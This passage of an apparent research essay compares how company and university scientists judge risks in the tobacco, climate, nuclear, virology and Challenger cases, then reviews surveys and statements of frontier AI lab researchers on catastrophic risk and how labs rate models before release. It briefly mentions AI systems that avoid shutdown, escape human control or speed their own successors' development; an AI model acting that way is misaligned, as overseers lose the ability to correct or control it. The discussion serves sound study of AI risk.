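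The scientists rated four stages, from producing nuclear energy to storing the waste permanently, on a scale from 1 (extreme risk) to 5 (no risk). Their average ratings were close to 3 ("some risk"), while the public's were between 2.1 and 2.3. A later analysis, *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, 1997), found that women saw substantially more nuclear risk than men. Differences in scientific training did not explain this, and the effects of sex and field were additive.

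Federal employees in this survey answered much like business employees, whereas government toxicologists in the United States and Canada answered much like those at universities. One plausible reason is that the federal government produced nuclear waste itself, while many government toxicologists regulate chemicals that others make. An employer's stake in the technology may therefore matter more than whether the employer is public or private.

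### What an affiliation effect can mean

There are at least three explanations for an affiliation effect, and more than one can be true at once.

- **Selection:** people choose employers that suit their views, and employers choose people whose views suit them. The tobacco industry did this when it filled its advisory board with scientists who had not endorsed the link between smoking and cancer.
- **Influence:** people change their minds after they take the job, because of their pay, their colleagues or the problems they work on.
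- **Different evidence:** people in one group see results that the others do not, as a few Philip Morris managers did with the company's secret research in Germany.

A single survey can't show whether scientists chose employers who shared their views or changed their views after being hired. Suppose that, of 200 new toxicologists, 100 believe that chemicals that cause cancer in animals will usually cause it in people, and 100 are sceptical. In one scenario, 30 believers and 70 sceptics join companies, the rest join universities, and nobody changes their mind. In another, companies and universities each hire 50 believers and 50 sceptics, but over the next ten years 20 believers in companies become sceptics and 20 sceptics at universities become believers. In both scenarios, a survey after ten years would find that 30% of company toxicologists and 70% of university toxicologists are believers.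 It would also find the same result if those 40 people changed their minds because of evidence that only their own employer had. Surveys that compare AI researchers in companies and universities have the same problem.

To separate selection from influence, researchers could survey students before their first job and again years later. They could also follow scientists who move between companies and universities. Differences in views before people start work would point to selection, while shifts after a move would point to influence or new evidence.

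Experiments can help with the third explanation. For *The Interplay of Science, Values, and Experiences Among Scientists* (1992), researchers telephoned 1,461 scientists and read each one a summary of mainstream thinking on dioxin, radon or second-hand tobacco smoke, but named the substance to only half of the scientists. Everyone who heard about the same substance got the same summary, which reduces the differences in evidence. The experiment does not show whether people brought their views to the job or acquired them there.

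Political views are one possible source of selection. Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that some elite groups' concern about new technologies is partly a substitute for criticism of American society. However, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important predictor of perceived nuclear risk among state legislators but not among scientists.

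None of these explanations shows who is right. An employer may change a scientist's mind by showing her good evidence, and someone who joins a company because he thinks its products are safe may be correct. Using university scientists' judgments as the standard would assume that they are right. In the dispute over behavioural tests, Ford and colleagues cite a review of 814 studies in which only 2 of 17 common mouse tests for anxiety reliably detected the effects of anti-anxiety drugs. This supports industry scientists' doubts about the tests' reliability, but it does not show that the chemicals are harmless.

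The wording of the questions is another obstacle. Two toxicologists might both put the chance that an animal carcinogen harms people at 70%, but only one might call that "reasonably sure". The share who agree therefore can't be converted into a ratio of probabilities like the one between Fouchier and his critics. A better survey would ask for the probability that specific chemicals harm people, choosing chemicals whose effects on people researchers didn't yet know but expected to measure within a few years. Comparing the answers with those measurements could then show which group had been more accurate.

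## Mechanisms that recur across the precedents

Surveys show that scientists with different employers can judge the same risk differently, but rarely show how that happens. The historical cases are more useful here because they often show where people with similar evidence reached different conclusions or said different things.

Six mechanisms might explain the differences. An employer may withhold what its scientists believe. Scientists may demand more proof of a danger, omit a route to disaster from a model, combine favourable assumptions, or compare their work with something worse. An organisation may divide knowledge among its staff and lose the people who object.

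### Withholding

Withholding occurs when scientists correctly interpret the evidence about a risk in private, but their employer tells the public something else.

Tobacco companies and Exxon clearly hid their private judgments of the risks. Nuclear officials did this less, though the government kept Leo Szilard's petition secret until 1958. Nobody has shown that virologists in the dispute over the ferret experiments hid theirs, but there is no archive of their internal papers to check.

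The best rival explanation is that executives didn't know what the chemists had found because they had never read the memos. That could explain some of the cigarette companies' statements in the 1950s, but not the conduct of people who had seen the research. Brown and Williamson's lawyer called nicotine addictive the same month he advised against giving the Surgeon General the research on it.

### Raising the standard of proof

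People can agree on how probable a danger is and still disagree about whether anyone has established it, because they require different amounts of evidence. A reasonable standard depends on what each kind of mistake would cost:

required probability = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a danger would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the danger is 10% likely. For a company, the balance may be reversed, because a false alarm ruins its sales while the harm from a missed danger falls mostly on its customers. If a false alarm would hurt the company nine times as much as a missed danger, it makes sense for the company to act only once the danger is 90% likely. Suppose a health official uses the first threshold, a company executive uses the second, and both think there is a 70% chance that a product causes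 cancer. The official issues a warning and the executive calls the link unproven, although they agree about the evidence.

*Subconscious value influences on science* (Elliott, Resnik and Lipworth, 2025) argues that interests can influence a scientist's standards of evidence without the scientist noticing. For example, a scientist has to decide whether to require 90%, 95% or 99% statistical significance, and there is often no purely scientific reason to choose one over the others.

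The cigarette companies repeatedly raised the standard of proof in public, and Exxon stressed uncertainty long after its own researchers had accepted the mainstream view. The evidence from the nuclear and virology cases is weaker. General Groves dismissed reports of radiation deaths in Japan as propaganda, but the planners of the Castle tests once kept a safety rule about winds because nobody had proved they could drop it. Fouchier discounted the accidents at the CDC because nobody had been infected.

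Demanding strong proof of harm may also reflect ordinary scientific caution, as it did for David Rutstein in early 1954. One way to tell caution from bias is to check whether the same person demands equally strong proof of safety. The cigarette companies called their products harmless without any such proof.

### Omitting a pathway

A model can correctly describe every route to disaster it includes and still greatly underestimate the risk because it leaves one out. Suppose scientists calculate a 1 in 100,000 risk from the accidents they know about but overlook another kind with a risk of 1 in 1,000. The total risk is about 101 in 100,000, and making the known accidents ten times rarer would reduce it by less than 1%.

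This mechanism is strongest in the nuclear case, where forecasters left out heavy fallout from the stratosphere and the designers of Castle Bravo gave too little weight to lithium-7. It also appears in virology, where Fouchier's estimate left out accidents outside his own laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review that found no identifiable direct cause for most laboratory-acquired infections. A calculation based on recognised accidents could therefore miss the most common way workers become infected.

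The company scientists made no important mistakes of this kind. Cigarette companies understood the flaw in low-tar cigarettes better than health officials did, and Exxon's researchers checked a cooling effect that mainstream climate models might have missed.

A forecast may omit something because nobody in the field knew about it. Such an omission makes the forecast wrong but doesn't create a gap between insiders and outsiders. The electromagnetic pulse from Starfish Prime is probably an example. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for the lithium-7 error, since the designers had no reason to want a low yield forecast.

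### Stacking favourable assumptions

Small errors can become very large when someone multiplies several uncertain numbers. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of an accident before it adds five safeguards, and each safeguard halves the risk. The true risk is then 1 in 32,000. If a safety assessment credits each safeguard with cutting the risk sixfold, it is too favourable by a factor of only 3 each time, but the errors multiply:

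3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The assessment gives a risk of about 1 in 7.8 million, which is 243 times too low.

Stacking is dangerous mainly when the errors are in the same direction, because errors in both directions would mostly cancel out. If each of the five factors were equally likely to be three times too favourable or three times too unfavourable, the final figure would be off by a factor of 3 in 20 of 32 cases, and 243 times too low in only one.

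There is some evidence that scientists' errors tend to favour the results they hope for. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites an analysis of scientific papers in which 96% of the statistical errors favoured the scientists' own hypotheses. A likely reason is that people recheck a disappointing result and find the mistake, but are less likely to recheck a result they hoped for.

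Fouchier's estimate is the only clear example among the four cases of favorable assumptions compounding. It was about 39 million times lower than his critics' lowest figure. He reached it in eight steps, which works out to about a ninefold reduction per step on average. He called his adjustments conservative, while Lipsitch and Inglesby called such assumptions "anticonservative". The Los Alamos physicists who studied atmospheric ignition chose mostly pessimistic assumptions.

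However, Fouchier's laboratory may have been much safer than average. Multiplying the effects of safeguards is correct if each number is right and no single failure defeats several safeguards at once.

### Comparing with something worse

Scientists asked how dangerous a project is may answer that something else is more dangerous. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, and Fouchier pointed out that nature was far more likely than a laboratory to cause the next pandemic.

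Such a comparison supports the work only if the work reduces the larger danger by more than the risk it adds. By the critics' figures for six laboratories, the ferret research would have to cut the natural risk of a pandemic by 2% to 20% to offset the risk it added. Knowing the size of the natural risk does not show whether the research would reduce it that much.

People can also choose a comparison that suits them. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) gives the example of someone who compares a politician they dislike with how politicians ought to behave, but compares one they like with how other politicians actually behave. Similarly, a virologist could compare a laboratory accident with a natural pandemic, while a critic could compare it with not doing the experiment.

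In a book about Cold War experts who advised the US government while privately working for weapons makers, the historian Benjamin Wilson describes a similar argument, that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, a review of the book, lists this claim among the parallels with present debates about technology. Wilson calls the policy that funded much of this research "development without deployment". The experts' private income gave them a reason to favour the policy, though it does not show that the policy was wrong.

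Tobacco companies and Exxon relied less on such comparisons. Cigarette makers promoted low-tar brands as better than ordinary ones, and many of ExxonMobil's advertisements stressed the cost of climate policy.

Sometimes the comparison is correct. Given what physicists knew in 1942, a German bomb was a serious possibility, so fearing it was not a sign of bias. That fear was a much weaker reason to continue the work after Germany surrendered.

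### How sincere people reach convenient conclusions

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that this tendency has limits. People try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up a welcome belief if they can't find enough support for it. But they don't notice that they have searched their memories mainly for helpful facts and rules, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity".

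Several of the mechanisms could arise without any dishonesty, when people protect a belief they prefer. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, people may examine unwelcome evidence more thoroughly than welcome evidence, or apply different rules to each. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* suggests that people faced with an offensive hypothesis may ask themselves "*Must* I believe this?" Almost any study has some flaw that would let them answer no. However, the experiment behind this suggestion could not distinguish it from other explanations.

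Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can keep a partisan role out of their private judgments. They gave 112 people information about a company and had them act as its buyers, its sellers or advisers to either side. Each adviser then privately estimated the company's value, with extra pay for coming close to the value chosen by a panel of impartial experts, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million. Even advisers on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a biased estimate, favoured their own side.

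The advisers also underestimated how biased they were. Sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, but the two groups' average estimates were nearly $8 million apart. In a similar experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

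The effect was smaller among professionals. Moore and colleagues asked 130 auditors to judge five difficult accounting cases. Auditors told they worked for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for an outside investor. The roles were imaginary, so a real client might have had more influence.

From these experiments, we would expect biased private judgments at tobacco companies and Exxon, but the scientists there mostly agreed with outsiders. One possible reason is that the advisers in the experiments had just argued for a client, while chemists such as Claude Teague were employed to find out what the evidence showed. Another is the limit Kunda described. People can defend a wide range of values for an unfamiliar company, but by the late 1950s it was much harder to defend the view that smoking was harmless.

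It is also difficult to prove that a motive caused a particular judgment, because people often want their existing beliefs to be true. In an experiment described by Hutmacher and colleagues, Celniker and Ditto measured participants' beliefs and wishes separately before asking them to judge the quality of a fictitious study, and both affected the judgments. Fouchier wanted his experiments to continue, but he also had years of experience without a recorded infection, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to his estimate.

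Evidence on whether researchers' views bias their findings is mixed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined 158 researchers in 71 teams who had stated their views on immigration policy and then analysed the same data on the effects of immigration. They reported that ideology influenced the results. But in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) found a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 contrary data points from four teams. Once they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

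Asking people to be careful may help only if they are asked early. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people showed less bias if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments to others, but not if they were told afterwards.

### Normalised deviance before the Challenger accident

Groups can also come to accept a danger gradually. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew, because the rubber-like O-rings that sealed its booster rocket joints had failed. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected to launching in the cold. A presidential commission found that NASA had known about O-ring damage for years, and the press concluded that managers had knowingly taken the risk to stay on schedule.

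The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with much the same suspicion. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose the accident as an example of misconduct, then discovered in the thirteenth month of her research that the most controversial actions that looked like violations had followed NASA's rules. For example, the commission thought a manager who "waived" a launch constraint had ignored it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review.

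Vaughan found that the same sequence preceded launch after launch. Engineers found O-ring damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, sometimes made a repair, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next flight's safe return then became a reason to accept similar damage, and later somewhat more. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, and the engineers who opposed the final launch had helped write the earlier risk assessments.

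Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident was a "mistake, not misconduct". Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, objected, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because the managers had heard a specific warning the night before and could have delayed the launch. Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years of smaller decisions before it, and it helps explain why the warning failed. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade managers that the launch was unsafe. By then, they had to prove the danger, whereas a more cautious organisation would have required proof of safety.

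The closest parallel in the four cases is the 1952 Ivy Mike test, whose fallout happened to miss the nearest inhabited atoll. This made it easier for planners to avoid evacuations before Castle Bravo. The lack of recorded infections in earlier experiments likewise reassured Fouchier.

### Dividing knowledge and losing dissenters

An organisation can misjudge a risk if the people who decide never see all the evidence. At Philip Morris, only a few managers knew about the research in Cologne. In the Manhattan Project, Arthur Compton had apparently not seen the best calculations on atmospheric ignition, and officials filed away Szilard's petition instead of passing it to the president.

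Vaughan found that important information can get lost even when nobody hides it. Everyone involved with the boosters knew about the O-ring damage, but it looked less serious as reports moved up the organisation. Pre-launch reviews began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, but by the end the most senior managers got two pages and ten minutes. Outside safety inspectors visited infrequently and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

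Resignations can make a group more confident without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 of a laboratory's 100 scientists think its work is too dangerous. If half of them resign and 8 of the other 80 leave for unrelated reasons, 10 of the remaining 82 are worried, and their share falls from 20% to 12%. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos had this effect on a very small scale.

Critics who stay may not be independent either. Matias, citing Wilson, reports that Hans Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin became known for an article opposing a weapon they had supported in their first draft. *Scientific American*'s editors had steered them towards opposing it, and both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

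This mechanism is weaker at Exxon. The company ended its tanker project and laid off staff, but it let its scientists publish and sent their conclusions to executives. The mechanism is also weak in virology, where supporters and critics argued openly in journals. However, in the CDC accidents, workers received dangerous samples without knowing what was in them.

Organisations can have good reasons to divide knowledge, as the US Army did in wartime. Dissenters may also lose an argument because their evidence is weak, and hindsight can then make them look wiser than they were. The *Challenger* commission called the seven working engineers who had opposed the launch to testify, but did not call any of the eight others in the discussion.

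### Testing the pattern

In the table, "strong" means a mechanism explains much of the divergence in a case, "weak" means it played a small part or the evidence is indirect, and "absent" means there is no good evidence for it.

| Mechanism | Tobacco | Exxon | Nuclear weapons | Gain-of-function virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Strong | Strong | Weak | Absent |
| Raising the standard of proof | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
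| Omitting a pathway | Absent | Absent | Strong | Strong |
| Stacking favourable assumptions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Strong |
| Comparing with something worse | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Dividing knowledge and losing dissenters | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak |

No mechanism is strong in all four cases. Three are at least weakly present in all four, but this is not very informative, because anyone who looks hard enough can find traces of a loosely defined mechanism in almost any large organisation.

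The table also supports the idea that the company cases were mainly failures of disclosure. Both companies withheld information extensively, and they raised the standard of proof mostly in public statements that their own scientists' work contradicted. The nuclear and virology cases involved more errors and disputes over estimates. The argument about using the bomb on Japan fits this division less well, because it was a political disagreement that better calculations could not have settled.

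Scientists who raised the alarm also missed pathways to harm and compared risks with worse dangers. The biologists at Asilomar overlooked a way for their weakened bacteria to survive, and physicists compared the Brookhaven collider with asteroids. Both can therefore occur even when scientists discuss a risk openly, so they do not explain silence. Withholding is a better explanation, since the biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium announced their concerns publicly.

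The companies may differ from the other two cases more because of the evidence than because of who employed the scientists. Epidemiologists had measured the harm from smoking, and several groups of climate scientists had reached similar projections. Company scientists could not easily persuade themselves otherwise, so a company that wanted to reassure the public had to contradict its own scientists. Nobody had measured the chance that an altered influenza virus would escape and spread, so virologists could much more easily disagree in good faith. Hutmacher and colleagues note that motivated reasoning seems most common when information is ambiguous.

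The four cases are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because both companies faced strong evidence. But the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment and the industry scientists surveyed about chemicals that alter behaviour faced ambiguous evidence. In both studies, people's own judgments differed according to whom they worked for.

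## How researchers at frontier AI labs judge the risks of their work

In the most direct comparison so far, researchers at frontier AI labs appeared to see more danger than academics did, but the comparison included only seven current lab researchers. We might have expected the opposite, because the evidence about catastrophe from AI is also ambiguous. There is even less evidence on how much the labs' private views differ from their public ones, or on how well they forecast harm.

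### Surveys and interviews

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Like the Chicago scientists' votes on the atomic bomb, this is an opinion about policy. It doesn't tell us how probable the researchers think a catastrophe is, because someone who fears mass unemployment and someone who fears extinction could give the same answer.

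*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did ask for probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts considered up to 24 kinds of risk. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

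On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. They still put five risks above 10% if everyone took practical, cost-effective precautions.

These numbers are much higher than the 1% by 2030 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but the MIT study counted much smaller catastrophes. It included events that caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the other panel considered only those that would kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The MIT panelists were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered to take part, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried.

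The study by Saeri and colleagues is better evidence of what outside experts think than of what insiders think. They report results for the panel as a whole, and of the 227 members who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only 9 at frontier AI companies. About 120 of the panel claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, so if lab staff were equally common among them, the 21.5% includes the views of about five lab employees. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary of the study, also lists risk managers from financial companies and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes among the panel.

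*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. The study interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers invited, including seven who worked at frontier labs, four who used to and nine academics. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and were about AI systems that can do AI research. Such systems might design better successors, which would design even better ones, until people could no longer keep up.

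Twenty of the 25 researchers considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of those who were only slightly concerned were academics. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All the lab researchers took the possibility seriously and said their colleagues discussed it regularly. A PhD student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

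The interviews contain some evidence for each of the usual explanations of an affiliation effect. Lab researchers said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join labs, which would be a selection effect. Lab leaders encourage discussion of these risks, while academic culture rewards scepticism, so both workplaces may shape people's views. A former lab researcher offered a third explanation, that people inside the labs had seen one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false. More sceptical participants replied that because labs depend on investors, they have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

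The groups had only seven and nine people, so two or three different volunteers could have changed the pattern. Ten of the 25 participants joined through personal recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme, which probably favoured people worried about AI. A single author identified the themes in the interviews and used Anthropic's model Claude to classify participants' positions.

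### Industry researchers in general

Much larger surveys exist, but they don't separate frontier labs from other companies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from June and July 2024, about 77% of whom worked at universities or research organisations. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Hype was the main worry for 7% of company researchers, compared with 4% of those at universities. This is the effect of affiliation we would expect from toxicology, but it may not apply to frontier labs, because the survey's industry group also includes people who use AI to design medicines or recommend films.

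Severin Field, who later led the interview study, found a similar but weaker pattern in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey answered by 111 of the 1,090 people invited. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks averaged 3.57 among the 18 industry respondents and 3.27 among academics. With so few industry respondents, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.6, so it could easily be due to chance. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, but there were only ten of them, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

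Field suggests that experts disagree partly because many don't know the arguments. For example, 63% of participants had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to adopt similar means, such as avoiding shutdown. Those more familiar with the idea were less likely to think that people overstate the risks. However, the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation), and people who are already worried may be more likely to read about AI safety. Reading a short text barely changed participants' opinions, whichever text Field gave them.

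*But experts don't all agree about the risks!* explains the disagreement differently. The piece, from the website of a book that argues for stopping the development of superhuman AI, treats the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature, since engineers in a mature field rarely disagree this much about what a machine will do. This is plausible, but it does not show which side is right.

### Whether to ask for probabilities

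O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of a catastrophe. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how varied their concerns are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Instead, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common worry was deliberate malicious use, at 10.6% of answers. Only 3.4% concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control.

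Older surveys support part of this criticism. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified that humans would lose control of AI. Losing control is only one way such a disaster could happen, so the second figure should have been lower. A 2023 repeat of the survey with 2,778 researchers led to headlines about a 5% chance of extinction, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the repeat survey may have been biased towards alarm.

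But a researcher's single greatest worry doesn't reveal how likely they think each risk is. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century might still write "misinformation" because it is already happening, so the 3.4% doesn't mean that the other researchers dismiss existential risk. The survey also dates from mid-2024, before much of the recent progress in AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that the researchers closest to AI are the most uncertain about it, as MacKenzie's work on the certainty trough would predict. Their survey shows more clearly that researchers have different concerns, which doesn't establish uncertainty because each researcher could be quite sure of their own.

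| Study | When people answered | Participants | Known to work at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | 272 | 9 |
| Field and colleagues | August to September 2025 | 25 | 7, plus 4 who had left |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 | Not counted separately |
| Field | Before February 2025 | 111 | Not counted separately |

Together, these studies identify at most 16 current employees of frontier labs. All of them answered before public concern suddenly grew in the summer of 2026.

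### What named researchers have said

Individual researchers have been much more forthcoming. By February 2026, Axios (2026) was reporting warnings and resignations at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He then told the BBC that AI staff are "genuinely frightened," according to The News International (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar warning.

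The table also includes statements by Neel Nanda, Geoffrey Hinton, Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. Nanda's comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Hinton's from the book's website, and Yampolskiy's and LeCun's from Field.

| Person | Relation to the labs | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic in September 2026 | "A strong chance" that AI ends humanity in the near term unless development slows soon (September 2026) |
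| Evan Hubinger | Works at Anthropic | Over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade (September 2026) |
| Neel Nanda | Works at Google DeepMind | At least 10% chance of human extinction (undated) |
| Paul Christiano | Formerly at OpenAI | "Meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (September 2026) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Formerly at Google | Over 50% chance that AI kills everyone (undated) |
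| Roman Yampolskiy | University researcher | 99% chance of an existential catastrophe (2024) |
| Yann LeCun | At Meta when he said it | Effectively zero (before February 2025) |

Insiders and outsiders don't consistently differ in how much risk they see. The most dismissive judgment came from a senior scientist at a company developing frontier models, and the most alarmed from a university researcher. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI scientist, is also dismissive. Comparing Hubinger with Yampolskiy would suggest that outsiders see about ten times as much danger as insiders, but replacing Yampolskiy with Ng would suggest that they see less.

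The few researchers who speak out are not a representative sample, and neither are the memos that lawyers choose to publicise. If the most worried 2% of lab researchers were a hundred times as likely to speak publicly as the rest, they would make about two-thirds of the public statements. News coverage can add to the distortion. Axios reported that Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views, and a researcher who quietly stays in the job would not attract such attention.

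*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by lab employees, represents far more people. Its signatories agreed that there is "a real risk" that AI capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so serious concern is not confined to junior staff or safety teams. The statement gives no probability for this risk. It shows that concern is common at the labs, but not what share of researchers are concerned, because nobody knows how many employees read it and chose not to sign.

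Outsiders are also getting harder to tell from insiders. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic among its co-authors, along with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics who warn about AI. Another co-author, Dawn Song, listed the University of California, Berkeley, as her affiliation, but had signed the July statement as a vice president of Meta. Anton Korinek listed both the University of Virginia and Anthropic.

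### Forecasts of progress

Some lab researchers admit that they have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In comments on the July statement, Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that progress had surprised her "again and again", however often she updated her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also of Google, called the recent pace "a shock", even after three years of evaluating AI systems. These recollections come from people who wanted to slow AI down, but they fit the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress.

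More recent forecasts are more specific. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. Nine months earlier, a group of experts and superforecasters had given an 8% to 20% chance that a measure of the computing power effectively available for AI would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The forecasts concern different events, so the gap between them doesn't measure a disagreement. Because both have deadlines, in a few years they will be much easier to score than an estimate of the chance of extinction.

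### Private views and public statements

Unlike the cigarette companies' executives, leaders of several AI labs openly discuss the possibility of catastrophe, so any gap between their private and public views is more likely to be about how probable it is and how soon it might happen. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He added that their fear was "not a marketing stunt".

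Coxon had just resigned in protest, but two people still at Anthropic supported parts of his account. According to Nolan, Hubinger confirmed that people there really believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI (making sure it does what people want) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, the people with the most money and status to lose are also the most worried. But Marks was giving his own impression of his colleagues, and a confidential survey of staff at several labs would be much better evidence.

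Views of the risks may also differ between companies. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt trapped in a race, whereas OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". An average across the labs could hide this difference.

A company's public statements about risk also depend on who speaks for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, but its corporate communications rarely mentioned them and Google's leaders did not discuss them. Neither the Chinese lab DeepSeek nor its leaders discussed extreme risks. Reuters had reported that the Chinese government told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so the company's silence is weak evidence of what its scientists believe.

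Anthropic's leaders have been more explicit. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 edition notes that Amodei and three other senior figures signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and quotes the company's leadership warning of threats to "the lives of millions of people". At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

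We can't use these statements to measure how much lab researchers' private views of the risks differ from their public ones. The best evidence about their private views comes from a few current and former employees, mostly from Anthropic, and we have no archive of the labs' internal papers like those from tobacco companies and Exxon.

### How labs rate a model before release

Labs also make formal judgments about particular models. Before a release, staff test what the model can do, how it behaves when given a chance to misbehave, and whether safeguards would stop it. They combine the results into an overall rating and usually publish the reasoning in a system card, a long report on the model. Anthropic also publishes broader risk reports, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites reports from February and August 2026.

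Staff surveys are sometimes part of the evidence. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic reported that its researchers thought the model made them about four times as productive. This matters for risk because an AI that greatly speeds up AI research could leave less time to make its successors safe. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the estimate likely to be too high. Even if it were correct for the tasks people had in mind, research as a whole might speed up much less. Suppose researchers spend half of a project working and the other half waiting for experiments to run. If the work takes a quarter of the time but the waiting doesn't change, the project is only 1.6 times as fast:

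1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 1.6

Some tests compare a model's decisions with people's instead of relying on self-assessment. In one that Anthropic reported, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

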